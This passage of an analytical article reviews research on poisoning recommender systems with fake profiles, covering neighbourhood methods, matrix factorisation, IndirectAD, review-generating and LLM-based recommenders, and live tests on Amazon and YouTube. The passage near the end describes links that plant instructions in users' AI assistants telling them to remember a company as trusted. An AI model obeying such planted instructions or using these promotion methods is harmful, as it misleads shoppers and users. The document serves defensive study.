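| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 229% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 117% | 0.010 |

The user-based algorithm did far worse than the item-based one. Before the attack, users' top-40 lists contained an average of 0.57 target films; after 100 average profiles, they contained about eleven, half the target set. Even 25 average profiles raised predictions by more than a star. With the item-based algorithm, the number of target films rose from 0.24 to at most 0.8, so the large percentages in the table represent a small absolute change. Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based methods.

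One of their colleagues suspected that the small neighbourhood was to blame, since 20 places are easy to fill with fakes. They repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours and found that the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate overall, though the differences were very small. In Ana's example, going from three neighbours to five almost removed the fakes' advantage because both fakes were already neighbours, so the extra places could only go to honest buyers. With 100 fakes in the data, a wider neighbourhood probably lets in more fakes as well.

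The attacks also added a very large number of ratings. Each fake profile rated every film, because the algorithms discounted similarities based on few shared ratings. The average real user had rated about 134 films, so the 100 fakes supplied about a quarter of all the ratings despite being only 1.3% of the accounts. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings. Even their smallest attack had a poisoning ratio of 0.33%, nearly seven times the charger seller's. The results show how easily fakes could move a nearest-neighbour system that accepted them, but they are little guide to how many a seller would need on a large shop today. Yan and Van Roy later proved a bound on the distortion for another class of collaborative filters.

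### Predictions and lists

Lam and Riedl expected attacks to affect predictions and recommendation lists differently, and attacks on the item-based algorithm sometimes did. The random profiles changed its predictions by only 0.07 stars on average but more than tripled how often the target films appeared in the top 40. The average profiles changed predictions almost seven times as much but affected the lists less.

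The average shift can hide such an effect, because a small rise for users whose lists a film had only just missed barely changes the average but can put the film on those lists. Random profiles meant to demote the films made them appear over four times as often in the item-based lists, a result that remained unexplained. Lam and Riedl saw a similar reversal in small examples, where promoting a film to some users demoted it for others, but they were not sure why it happened.

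The top-40 figures count how many of 22 target films appear on a list. They can't be converted into an HR@20 for the charger, because a hit ratio measures how many users see one particular product.

### Which films moved most easily

Lam and Riedl expected films to be easier to manipulate if they had few ratings, had a high average rating or divided opinion. Only the number of ratings clearly mattered for recommendation lists, and only under the user-based algorithm. With that algorithm, it accounted for 87% of the variation in how much the average profiles increased a film's appearances on the lists, and films with few ratings gained most. A film's average rating was related to how far its predicted ratings moved but not to its place on the lists. How much opinion varied made no difference to either.

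The result for obscure films fits the way the algorithm chooses neighbours. If a film has only seven honest ratings, the algorithm can find at most seven honest neighbours for any user, and fakes can fill the remaining places without displacing anyone. New products also have few honest ratings, and their sellers have the most to gain from an early push. Lam and Riedl suggested that operators protect new items by collecting some first ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

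### Whether accuracy figures revealed the attack

None of the 24 attacks raised the mean absolute error by more than 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched only that measure would have seen very little. The increase was small because the measure averages over all 3,404 films, and the attacks changed predictions for only 22 of them. Users would be unlikely to notice a general loss of accuracy either, since MovieLens showed predictions only in half-star steps.

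Lam and Riedl set out to show that standard accuracy measures cannot reveal an attack, but concluded that the evidence neither supported nor refuted this. Some of the increases they measured were as large as the differences researchers treat as significant when comparing algorithms, so a sudden jump might reveal a crude attack, but it would not show the operator which profiles or products to look at. They also searched MovieLens itself for signs that people were promoting new films, after a long-standing user told them it happened often, and found none.

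### The answer to item-based methods

The advice to prefer item-based methods soon needed qualifying, because Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack specifically against them. In this attack, fake profiles give the highest rating to the target and to products that a chosen group likes, and the lowest rating to everything else. This makes the target's column of ratings resemble those of the group's favourites.

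In Ana's example, four fake profiles that give A, B and the charger five stars and C one star would be enough to raise her item-based prediction for the charger from 1.0 to 4.0. C would no longer resemble the charger, and B, which Ana gave four stars, would become the only product that did. In a table this small, a very weak resemblance determines the prediction, but the mechanism is the same in a large one.

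Mobasher and colleagues tested the attack on a smaller MovieLens set with 943 users. They targeted users who had given four or five stars to at least three of five horror films, among them *Alien*, *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The attack had a modest effect across all users, but within the targeted group the promoted film reached recommendation lists much more often than under the average attack. Even users who liked only two of the five films were strongly affected. On the same data, Williams and colleagues found that fake profiles equal to 1% of users, about ten accounts, raised item-based predictions for horror fans by about 0.6 stars and user-based predictions by more. They used the profile length that worked best for each attack, so these results favour the attacker.

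Greg Linden, who had worked on Amazon's recommender, concluded from this research in *Attacking recommender systems* (2007) that spammers have less to gain from a personalised system than from a list of the most popular items. Spam in the list reaches everybody, but in a personalised system it reaches only users whose tastes are close to the fake profiles. His conclusion holds for a seller who wants the largest possible audience, but the charger's seller would do better to reach the few thousand of the million shoppers who have just bought a phone.

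## How fake profiles change models that learn hidden factors or read text

Most large recommenders train a model in advance instead of searching for similar profiles when a shopper arrives. The model describes every user and every product with a short list of numbers called hidden factors, and it predicts a user's preference for a product from how well their numbers match. Fake profiles change the target product's numbers, which can affect even shoppers who have rated none of the same products as any fake.

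### Matrix factorisation

The simplest model of this kind multiplies each of a user's factors by the product's matching factor and adds up the results. If Ana's factors are 1.2 and −0.5 and the charger's are 0.5 and 1.0, her score for the charger is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.1. A factor may match something recognisable, such as price, but training sets the numbers and nobody labels them.

The method is called matrix factorisation because it replaces the huge table of users and products with two much smaller ones. For a shop with a million users and 100,000 products, the full table has 100 billion cells, but a model with 100 factors needs only 110 million numbers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* that nobody could complete an arbitrary table from a few known cells. The method has to assume that a small number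 of factors explains most of what people like.

One common training procedure alternates between the two thin tables. It holds the products' factors still while it solves for the users', then holds the users' still while it solves for the products', and repeats. With a single factor, the product's number q is the one that minimises

Σ (r − pq)² + λq²

where the sum runs over everyone who rated the product, r is a user's rating and p is that user's factor. The operator chooses λ, a small positive number that keeps q close to zero unless enough ratings justify a larger value. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σp(r − pq) = λq, and therefore

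q = Σpr / (Σp² + λ)

The three honest buyers gave the charger 2, 2 and 1. Subtracting 3, the middle of the scale, turns their ratings into −1, −1 and −2, and a fake five-star rating into +2. This example assumes that every user's factor is 1 and that λ is also 1.

| Real ratings | Fake fives | q | Prediction (3 + q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −4 / (3 + 1) = −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | (−4 + 8) / (7 + 1) = 0.50 | 3.50 |
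| 300 | 0 | −400 / (300 + 1) = −1.33 | 1.67 |
| 300 | 4 | (−400 + 8) / (304 + 1) = −1.29 | 1.71 |

The last two rows keep the same proportions of twos and ones. Four fakes add 1.5 stars to a product with three honest ratings and 0.04 stars to one with 300.

This calculation holds the users' factors fixed. Full training would also learn the fake profiles' factors from all their ratings and then adjust the real users' factors, so the final shift could be larger or smaller.

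When every p equals 1, the model does little more than average the ratings. The charger in the full-sized marketplace has 200 honest ratings averaging two stars and 500 fake fives, so its prediction is 4.14, the same as its displayed average. Predictions become personal when p differs between shoppers, and those differences can make a fake five-star rating lower some shoppers' predictions. Suppose the four fakes in the small example had a factor of −1 instead of 1. Then q would be (−4 − 8) / 8 = −1.5, and a shopper whose factor is 1 would get a prediction of 1.5, lower than before the attack. Only shoppers with a factor of −1 would see their prediction rise, from 4.0 to 4.5. The other ratings in a fake profile determine its factors, and therefore which shoppers' predictions the fake five-star rating raises.

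### When the data are purchases

Purchase data contains no low ratings. Weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF), a standard method for learning from such data, records 1 if a user bought a product and 0 if not. It gives the zeros less weight because the user may never have seen the product. In one experiment in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) gave each recorded interaction 20 times the weight of a zero.

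With those weights, one factor, and every p equal to 1, the charger's 200 honest buyers give it a score of 4,000 / 1,003,801, or about 0.004. Adding the 500 fake buyers raises the score to 14,000 / 1,013,801, or about 0.014. The score more than triples but stays close to zero because nearly a million people who did not buy the charger pull it down. With star ratings, only the charger's own raters entered the sum. Platform size therefore affects this kind of model much more, and a seller gains most by targeting a group of users with similar factors.

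### A problem inside a problem

The hand-written designs, such as the average and bandwagon attacks, settle the fake ratings in advance. An attacker who computes them has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

choose F to maximise: hits( θ*(F) )

where θ*(F) minimises: L(real data; θ) + L(F; θ)

F is the fake data, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model, L is the training penalty, and hits is the number of real users whose lists include the target item. The lower line describes the shop's ordinary training. In the upper line, the attacker chooses F, and the value of that line depends on the model the shop would have after training. Published attacks also cap the number of fake profiles and usually the number of products in each.

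There are too many possible versions of F to try them all. Tang and his co-authors experimented on an artificial dataset with 100 fake profiles and 300 products. Each profile could include or leave out each product, which makes 2^30,000 possible sets of fake data. The usual method starts with random fake data. A program calculates how a small change in each fake entry would affect the result, moves each entry in the direction that helps the attacker, retrains the model and repeats. In the small charger example, where four of the seven ratings are fake, adding one star to one fake rating would raise the prediction by 1/8 of a star. With 304 ratings, the same change would raise the prediction by 1/305 of a star.

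Hits are hard to optimise in this way because they change in jumps. Suppose two rival products score 2 for a user and the target scores 0. Raising the target's score to 1 doesn't put it at the top of the list, so a program that counted only first places would register no progress. Researchers therefore use a smooth penalty instead. Tang and colleagues convert the scores into shares that add up to one and take the negative logarithm of the target's share. In this example, the share rises from 6% to 16% and the penalty falls from 2.76 to 1.86, so the program can detect the improvement.

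An attacker can't run the inner step on the shop's own recommender, so they train a substitute model (also called a surrogate) on whatever data are available. They compute fake profiles that work against the substitute and submit them to the real system. The profiles can transfer because two different models trained on the same purchases often learn similar associations between products. But transfer isn't guaranteed, and the profiles may have a larger or smaller effect on the real system than on the substitute.

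### From full knowledge to partial knowledge

Li and colleagues worked out the first attacks of this kind on matrix factorisation in 2016. They assumed the attacker knew the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings, following the cryptographic principle that a security analysis should assume the opponent knows the system. In tests on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings, computed profiles moved a chosen film's predicted rating further than random ones did. They also considered an attacker who wants to leave a "light trace" by promoting one film while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. They measured predicted ratings and prediction error, but not how many users would have had the film on their recommendation lists.

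Tang and colleagues found a mistake in earlier attacks of this kind. Changing the fake data also changes the trained model, but those attacks left this indirect effect out of their calculations. For many models the omission is serious, because fake purchases affect real users' scores only through the numbers that the model learns. On the artificial dataset, with 900 real users, an attack using the corrected calculation put the target item in the top ten for 57% of them. Tracing the effect back through only the last 5% of training steps took much less computation and still reached 37%. The accuracy of recommendations for real users barely changed. These success rates are far higher than a seller could expect, since there was one fake profile for every nine real users and the attacker had an exact copy of the recommender.

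Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the approach to neural networks. Matrix factorisation multiplies a user's factors by a product's, while their main test model also passes the factors through several network layers that can learn more complicated patterns. With fake profiles equal to 5% of users, the attack put randomly chosen films on 0.99% of real users' lists in a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings. The best earlier attack did almost as well. An attacker who knew only 30% of the ratings still achieved 0.92%, which suggests that hiding most of the data protects a shop very little. In the music dataset Last.fm, unpopular items reached about 53 times as many users as before, although such a multiple can be large simply because an item started with almost no exposure.

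In a marketplace of a million users, 5% means 50,000 accounts. The charger's seller has 500.

### IndirectAD

Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD, published in November 2025, for attackers with few fake profiles. A target product that hardly anyone wants is difficult to promote directly, so the attacker promotes a second product that the intended audience is more likely to accept, and links the target to it by putting both in the same fake profiles. Mao and colleagues call the second product the trigger item, after Trojan attacks, in which a model trained on doctored examples gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears.

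For the charger, the trigger might be a phone case that sells well to people with new phones. If a fake profile contains the case and other things these people buy, training gives the profile factors close to theirs. The profile also contains the charger, so training pulls the charger's factors in the same direction, and its score rises for real owners of new phones. The fives in the earlier example backfired because they came from profiles with the wrong factors, and including the trigger item is a way to correct that.

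The attacker first trains a substitute model on part of the platform's data. The attacker then runs one round of optimisation for each candidate trigger and chooses the product whose penalty falls most. Finally, the attacker solves the two-level problem, this time with a penalty that gives equal weight to the target and the trigger.

Mao and colleagues used four public datasets: Amazon books, Amazon arts and crafts supplies, games on Steam, and MovieLens films. They attacked WRMF, which also served as the substitute, and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. ItemAE compresses and then reconstructs each product's record of interactions, and Mult-VAE does something similar with each user's record. For comparison, they also ran the attack by Tang and colleagues, which promotes the target directly. The table gives HR@20 for WRMF.

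| Dataset | Poisoning ratio | Fake profiles | No attack | Direct attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Books | 0.05% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Arts | 0.1% | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Arts | 0.05% | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam | 0.1% | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| Steam | 0.05% | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens | 0.1% | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
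| MovieLens | 0.05% | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

IndirectAD had a higher hit ratio than the direct attack in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and ratio. Fake profiles computed against WRMF also worked on the neural networks. On Books at the 0.05% ratio, they raised the target's hit ratio from zero to 0.10% with ItemAE and to 0.48% with Mult-VAE.

Even a crude way of choosing the trigger helped, though less than the full method. When the researchers picked a trigger by how much better it already ranked with the target group than with everyone else, the Books result at 0.05% was 0.10%. The full method reached 0.38%, and the direct attack achieved nothing.

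### How much the IndirectAD results prove

These percentages represent very few people. All the Books figures for this test are multiples of 0.0952%, which is one person in 1,050. If that was the size of the test group, 0.38% was four people and 1.14% was twelve. The MovieLens results at the lower ratio are even weaker evidence, because WRMF's hit ratio without any attack differed by almost half a percentage point between the two rows, which is more than the gain from adding one fake profile.

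The main results also come from a favourable audience. Mao and colleagues sorted users into ten groups with similar histories and aimed the attack at one group, whose shared tastes make it easier to find one trigger that appeals to everybody in it. When they aimed at a random third of all users instead, the WRMF result on Books fell from 1.14% to 0.40% at the higher ratio and from 0.38% to 0.01% at the lower one. Mult-VAE was more vulnerable, at 0.33% even with five fakes and a random audience.

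The zero for the direct attack is uncertain. In later repeated runs on Books, again with WRMF and randomly chosen users, the direct attack reached 0.31% with ten fakes and 0.15% with five, while IndirectAD reached 0.74% and 0.19%. IndirectAD was still clearly better at the 0.1% ratio (ten fakes), but at 0.05% (five fakes) the two results differed by less than the variation between runs. The evidence that an intermediate product helps is therefore good at the 0.1% ratio and for like-minded audiences, but weak for a random audience at 0.05%.

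Even a successful attack barely changed the target's rank for most users. In another set of runs on Books, the hit ratio was about 1% and the target's average position was around 19,650th out of 20,679 books. Because the attack moved the book to the top for only a few people, an operator who monitored its average rank might see nothing unusual.

Results from five fake profiles among thousands of users also may not apply to 500 among a million. Mao and colleagues calculated the ratio from the half of the data that the attacker could see, so five fakes were only about 0.02% of all the users in the Books dataset, which makes the result more impressive. But the average book had only eight recorded interactions, so a few fake ones could change its record a lot. Similarly, the charger's 500 fake buyers would outnumber its 200 real ones, but they would not outnumber the real buyers of a product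 with 50,000.

If the results did carry over, 500 fakes aimed at a like-minded group of 100,000 shoppers would put the charger on about 380 lists. In the earlier example, 500 refunded reviews cost $4,500, so the seller would pay about $12 for each person reached, though some of them might see the charger many times. Refunded buyers would also suit this attack less well than accounts that one operator runs in bulk, because the attack requires control of each profile's other purchases, and real customers choose those themselves.

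Mao and colleagues did not test the attack against anti-abuse systems, so they do not claim it would work on a commercial platform. They also warn that an attacker with data from an unrelated platform might do worse. In their detection tests, a simple score based on which products appear together in a profile rated a fake profile as more suspicious than an honest one 72% of the time at the higher ratio and 67% at the lower, where guessing would give 50%. A published detector for fake profiles did so at most 22% of the time, which means it usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than real users.

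### Recommenders that read reviews

A product with few ratings may still have long and informative reviews, and some recommenders use them. DeepCoNN, a well-known example, builds its description of each user from the reviews they have written, and its description of each product from the reviews it has received. In such a system, besides persuading shoppers, a fake review adds its words to the data from which the model learns what the charger is and who would like it.

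*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2025) presents an attack called RAGAN that generates ratings and text together. RAGAN models the ratings in its fake profiles on those of real users. A commercial language model writes the reviews from the product's description and picture, with some genuine reviews as examples. RAGAN then uses a substitute recommender that reads reviews to measure how well the profiles promote the target, and a detector to distinguish them from real ones. It adjusts the profiles to promote the target and evade the detector. This is again a two-level problem, but the inner step now trains two models.

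The table gives the results against DeepCoNN. Yang and colleagues measured the share of users whose top ten recommendations included the target (HR@10), which is stricter than HR@20. Without an attack, HR@10 was zero in every case.

| Dataset | Users | 0.5% fake profiles | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | 1,429 | 33.2% | 40.5% | 56.2% |
| Amazon car products | 2,928 | 17.8% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
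| Yelp | 1,599 | 8.4% | 11.6% | 26.0% |

These hit ratios are many times those of IndirectAD, but the conditions were much easier, so the comparison between attacks is more informative than the absolute figures. The smallest attack used ten times the charger seller's poisoning ratio, and the default of 3% would mean 30,000 accounts in the marketplace. The catalogues were also tiny. The musical instruments dataset had only 900 products, so a list of ten covered more than 1% of them. In the same dataset, even the old random design put the target on 26% of users' lists under WRMF at the 3% ratio, compared with 63% for RAGAN.

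Better text made the attack stronger. When Yang and colleagues stopped giving the language model genuine reviews as examples, the hit ratio against DeepCoNN fell from 56% to 41% for musical instruments and from 26% to 23% on Yelp. An attacker with only half the data still reached 52% and 24%.

The examples also helped against WRMF, which is less expected because WRMF reads no text. The hit ratio for musical instruments was 63% with the examples and 56% without. Better reviews probably improved the substitute model, which reads reviews and guides the choice of ratings, and so led to better fake ratings. A shop that ignores review text when it trains its recommender is therefore not fully protected from attacks that use it.

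The evidence that RAGAN's profiles would escape detection is weaker. The generated reviews scored well on a measure of natural-sounding language, and a plot showed the fake profiles mixed in with real ones. But the plot used descriptions of the profiles from the attack's own detector, which the generator had been trained to fool. Yang and colleagues argue that existing detectors would not be a fair test because they mostly use ratings, which leaves open how well an independent detector would do.

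### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders list a shopper's recent purchases as text and ask a language model to name the next product. The text begins with the operator's instructions, known as the prompt, which may include worked examples. Such a model uses the meaning of a product's title as well as who bought the product. This gives sellers a second way to influence the result, because on many marketplaces they write their own titles and can change them without a fake account.

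Earlier attacks on these systems usually assumed that the attacker could see the prompt or the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues assume neither in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (April 2026). In their two-stage attack, the attacker sees 20% of the purchase data and can ask the recommender for a limited number of recommendations.

The first program reconstructs the shop's recommender. A language model reads sample purchase histories and guesses what instructions the recommender could be using to make its predictions. The program scores each guess by how well a substitute model using it predicts real purchases, then combines and varies the best guesses until the score stops improving. The resulting instructions produce similar behaviour to the real ones but may be worded completely differently. In the tests, the substitute model had one billion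 parameters and the recommender under attack had three billion.

In the second stage, a language model rewrites the target's title in the style of products that the substitute often recommends, while still describing the same product. For example, the original title of a grey eyebrow pencil described it as waterproof, and the new title added that it was "long-wearing" and gave its weight. The attacker also submits fake purchase histories that place the target among popular products. The fake profiles amounted to 2% of users, and the targets were the five least popular products in each dataset.

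The attack had small effects. Among Amazon beauty products, it raised HR@10 from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 3.9 times, but it amounts to about twelve more people in a dataset of 40,226 users, and it took about 800 fake profiles. On Steam, HR@50, which counts appearances in the top fifty, rose from 0.08% to 0.16%. On the book review site Goodreads, the attack never put a target book in anyone's top ten. It put one in the top fifty for 0.066% of users, and an older method that adds stray punctuation to the title got the same result without any fake profiles.

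The comparison with crude methods raises doubts about how much the elaborate parts of the attack contribute. On the beauty products, inserting spelling mistakes and adding random fake profiles gave an HR@10 of 0.0318%, compared with 0.0405% for the full attack. Differences of a few people in 40,000 are easy to get by chance, although each figure is an average of three runs. The more reliable finding is that changing a product's title, without adding any fake profiles, often changed how many people saw the product. Even the least popular products sometimes appeared on lists before any attack. A seller who can make a product's title resemble those of frequently recommended products therefore has some influence that no check on ratings or purchases could remove.

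The wording matters less if the shop limits what sellers can put in titles, or if its language model only reorders a list from another system. The tests covered neither case. They also used the products that are hardest to promote, so the wording might have a larger effect on a charger with 200 real buyers.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported "AI Recommendation Poisoning", which is easy to confuse with attacks on language-model recommenders. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 distinct examples of instructions that 31 companies had hidden in links, typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A click opens the user's own AI assistant with a request that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. This changes the saved memory of one person's assistant but does not affect the data or training of shop recommenders. It needs no ratings or fake profiles, and the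 user can undo it by deleting the saved entry. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

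## What has been shown on live platforms

Researchers usually test promotion attacks on a copy of a public dataset, with a recommender they have trained themselves. A live shop has fraud checks, newer data and customers who react to what they see, so the results may not apply there. A few researchers have attacked the operators' own recommenders on public websites. Studies of the subject also often cite an old incident at Amazon.

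### The Amazon incident of 2002

In December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, a guide by the television evangelist Pat Robertson, recommended a sex manual for gay men. The manual appeared in a list of items that customers had also "shopped for", which Amazon compiled automatically from what visitors viewed and bought. Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a summary of a CNET story, reports that Amazon removed the link after learning of it.

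Amazon investigated, and a spokeswoman said the pairing did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items. She named no culprit or method. A widely shared taste among Robertson's readers is therefore unlikely, but several other explanations are possible. In MetaFilter's *Amazon doctors recommendations* (2002), a forum discussion from the same week, one commenter guessed that people had bought both books to create the link. A few visits might have been enough if few people were viewing the guide. Another commenter had received the page's address from a friend. If people who passed it around also clicked on the manual, they would have accidentally strengthened the pairing. The best hint of a deliberate joke is that customers had also suggested the manual by hand in a separate section of the page, though they may have done so after hearing about the pairing.

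Academic accounts are more definite than this evidence allows. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy write that Amazon's system "was manipulated", though they add that the motive may not have been commercial. The incident shows that an automatic list could go badly wrong without hundreds of customers causing the error, but not that a seller could manipulate one for profit.

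### Changing one person's history

More detailed evidence came in 2013 from *Take This Personally*, in which Xing, Meng and colleagues attacked the public versions of YouTube, Google search and Amazon. Their method, profile pollution, requires no fake profiles. When someone opened a web page containing the attack, their browser sent hidden requests to the target site, which recorded them as videos watched, searches made or products viewed. The site then used this false history to personalise its suggestions.

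| Service | Accounts | What the team promoted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | New | 100 popular channels | All 100 |
| YouTube | 22 volunteers' own | One modest channel | 14 volunteers (64%) |
| Google search | New | 2,136 web pages | 729 pages (34%) |
| Amazon | New | 3,200 best-sellers | About 78% |

On new YouTube accounts, the promoted videos filled both personalised places in the suggestion list beside each of 114 test videos. The volunteers' accounts were a harder test because they had long viewing histories. For 14 volunteers, a promoted video appeared during each of three viewings. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 80%. Accounts with longer histories tended to be harder to manipulate, but one with almost 3,500 earlier views showed a promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

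The attack on Google counted as a success if it moved a web page up within the first ten results or into them from a later page of results. The table counts only the short-term version of the attack, which lasted at most four searches or ten minutes.

The Amazon test did not need volunteers, because the lists it targeted depended only on a visitor's latest search and recently viewed products. For the same reason, a shopper's next few visits would probably have removed the effect. The 78% figure applies only to best-sellers. When the team tried 3,000 products chosen at random, the attack succeeded less often for less popular products, because Amazon had fewer records connecting them to others. A poor charger with 200 buyers would probably have been hard to promote this way.

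These attacks mostly did not alter the data shared by all users, so they provide little evidence of what 500 fake profiles could do. One of the YouTube tests is more relevant. The team uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other, which gave each video fewer than 70 views. YouTube then recommended the second video to accounts whose polluted history contained the first, but never to unpolluted accounts. A few dozen staged viewings had therefore led a live recommender to link two items, but neither item had an established audience whose behaviour could outweigh those viewings.

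Xing and colleagues called their own attacks fragile. A site can block them by accepting only requests that carry a token it has issued, but it then learns less from what people do on other sites.

### Fake joint visits

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) attacked the shared data directly. Many sites list products that visitors to the current page also viewed, based on how often the same people visit both items. An attacker who adds enough joint visits to the charger and a popular phone can put the charger on the phone's page, where every visitor may see it.

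The attacker has to decide where to direct a limited number of visits. Suppose, using invented figures, that the charger's seller can produce 500. Getting onto the page of a leading phone takes 400 visits and reaches 50,000 people, while getting onto the page of a less popular model takes 100 and reaches 15,000. The seller does better to target five less popular models, which together reach 75,000 people. Yang, Gong and Cai treated the choice as an optimisation problem and tried the attack on synthetic data and on real web services, including YouTube and Amazon.

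Their best strategy requires knowing all the joint-visit counts, which sites rarely publish. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues) says that the version for an attacker who knows less works only against a simplified recommender.

### Learning from a site's own recommendations

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way around this lack of knowledge. A site's recommendations are public, and they reveal which items its model places close together. The team collected recommendation lists from Amazon, Airbnb, NetEase Music and MovieLens, and trained a substitute model to reproduce them. The table shows how many of a site's top ten recommendations also appeared in the substitute's output.

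| Site | Items collected | Match with the site's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 81% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 80% |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | 79% |
| Amazon, whole shop | 50,000 | 74% |

The Amazon result is striking because the sample for the whole shop covered only 0.014% of its products. But the test items came from the same collection as the training data (in Manhattan, the test used all 5,000 of them), so the scores show that the substitute could reproduce lists much like those it had learned from. They may overstate how well it would predict the rest of the catalogue.

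For ethical reasons, the team sent no fake profiles to these live sites and instead ran the attacks on local copies of public datasets. They promoted several items at once and measured the share of all top-ten places that those items took, so their figures are not comparable with ordinary hit ratios.

On a dataset of Amazon book ratings with eight million users, the new attack took 43% of the places in a neural recommender's results when fake profiles equaled 5% of users, compared with 11% for the old random design. At 0.1%, which would still require about 8,000 accounts, the new attack took 1.2% and the random design 0.9%.

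A test on a single product category is more relevant to the charger. The team added 100 fake profiles to a dataset of Amazon music ratings with 478,000 users, a poisoning ratio of 0.02%, to promote blues albums. The promoted albums took 43% of the top-ten places in that category. Products in this dataset had about three ratings each, so a few fake ratings could easily outnumber the honest ones, as they do for the charger. Small categories are also common in real shops. About three-quarters of the Amazon subcategories the team checked held fewer than 10,000 products.

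### Whether public data is enough for an attack

Aiolli, Conti and colleagues were more sceptical in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*. They used seven public datasets to simulate an attacker who has to collect ratings page by page with a crawler, a program that follows links.

The team used the complete data to find the users or products most similar to a chosen one, then checked how many of them could also be found from the crawler's data. The overlap reached 65% on a mid-size dataset and 90% on a small one.

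Attacks that used the crawled data mostly failed. The attacker read 0.5% of the pages and added fake profiles equal to 5% of users, following standard designs such as random, average and bandwagon. None of these attacks succeeded on the larger datasets. Most succeeded on FilmTrust, a small and fairly dense set with 1,507 users and about 2,000 films, though none did on BookCrossing, which has a similar number of users but 17,631 books. The fake profiles typically raised the target's predicted rating by about one star, which was rarely enough to put it in the top ten.

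Aiolli and colleagues concluded that crawled data would not be enough for a successful attack in practice, but they tested only hand-written designs, on one nearest-neighbour recommender and not on a live site. On BookCrossing, the attacks failed even with the complete ratings, so missing data was not the only obstacle. Zhang's team instead computed its fake profiles and learned from recommendation lists, which are easy to collect and condense the behaviour of all users. The two studies used different recommenders and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that scraping ratings and applying an old design is a weak attack on a large shop, and that keeping the ratings private would not stop a better attack.

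### What a test on a copy leaves out

Fake profiles cost nothing in a simulation, but the seller in the charger example loses $9 on each refunded buyer. At that rate, recruiting buyers equal to 5% of eight million users would cost about $3.6 million. Giving each profile fifty interactions, as in the 2021 attack, would cost even more. Yan and Van Roy suggest that shops could limit fake identities by asking for a credit card number, or could learn only from purchases, which they consider likely to be honest. Both measures are weaker against refunded buyers, who are real people paying with their own cards, but they would still make attacks that rely on clicks or invented accounts more expensive.

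Most simulations also train the model only once. Zhang and colleagues retrained theirs ten times as new ratings arrived, and the promoted items kept between 40% and 44% of the top-ten places. However, they attacked in every round, using fake accounts equal to 5% of users. The test therefore shows that repeated attacks can keep working despite retraining, but not how long the effect of a single attack would last.

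Large services commonly choose recommendations in stages. A fast model picks a few hundred candidates, a slower one ranks them, and business rules then remove or replace some results. Most simulations include only one model. If an attack made the charger a candidate for 10,000 shoppers and the second model kept it for one in ten, only 1,000 would see it. Something like these business rules limited the attacks in the live Amazon test. Attempts to promote a particular gift card succeeded only 5% of the time, partly because Amazon kept showing its own cards. Attempts to promote a television episode often produced the first or latest episode of the series instead.

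Fraud filters remove some fake ratings, but perhaps too late. He and colleagues found a 43% deletion rate for products with recruited reviewers. At that rate, 285 of the charger's 500 fake ratings would remain, still more than its honest ones. If deletion took as long as it did in their study, a recommender that updated daily could train on a typical deleted rating for more than seven weeks before it was removed. But Amazon may exclude suspicious ratings from training long before it deletes them from the page, or keep using them afterwards, and shoppers would see no difference.

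Unlike the users in a public dataset, real shoppers can respond to a bad recommendation, and the effect of their response depends on what the system learns from. Suppose the charger appears in 10,000 shoppers' recommendations, and 2% of those shoppers buy it and rate it two stars on average. The charger now has 900 buyers instead of 700, which strengthens the attack on a model trained on purchases. But its average rating falls from 4.14 to 3.67, which weakens the attack on a model trained on ratings. Shoppers who ignore the charger would also weaken the attack on any system that treats a lack of clicks as a bad sign.

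### What outsiders can measure

In live experiments from 2013 and 2017, major sites accepted false histories and learned from staged visits in which items were viewed together. The sites have had years to change their systems since then. Two recent disclosures by operators are only indirectly relevant. Amazon's 2025 risk assessment lists the inputs to its recommender, and Microsoft's 2026 report concerns the memory of AI assistants.

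500 fake profiles could plausibly promote the charger within a small category of products with few ratings, because attacks have succeeded in simulations with comparable ratios and no live result suggests that large sites are immune. The size of the effect is much harder to judge. Suppose an attack raised the charger's hit ratio from zero to 0.38%, as IndirectAD did for one book among like-minded readers. An auditor would need to inspect the lists of nearly 800 typical shoppers to have a 95% chance of finding the charger even once. New test accounts would be a poor substitute because they lack real shopping histories, and finding the charger once would not show why it was recommended.

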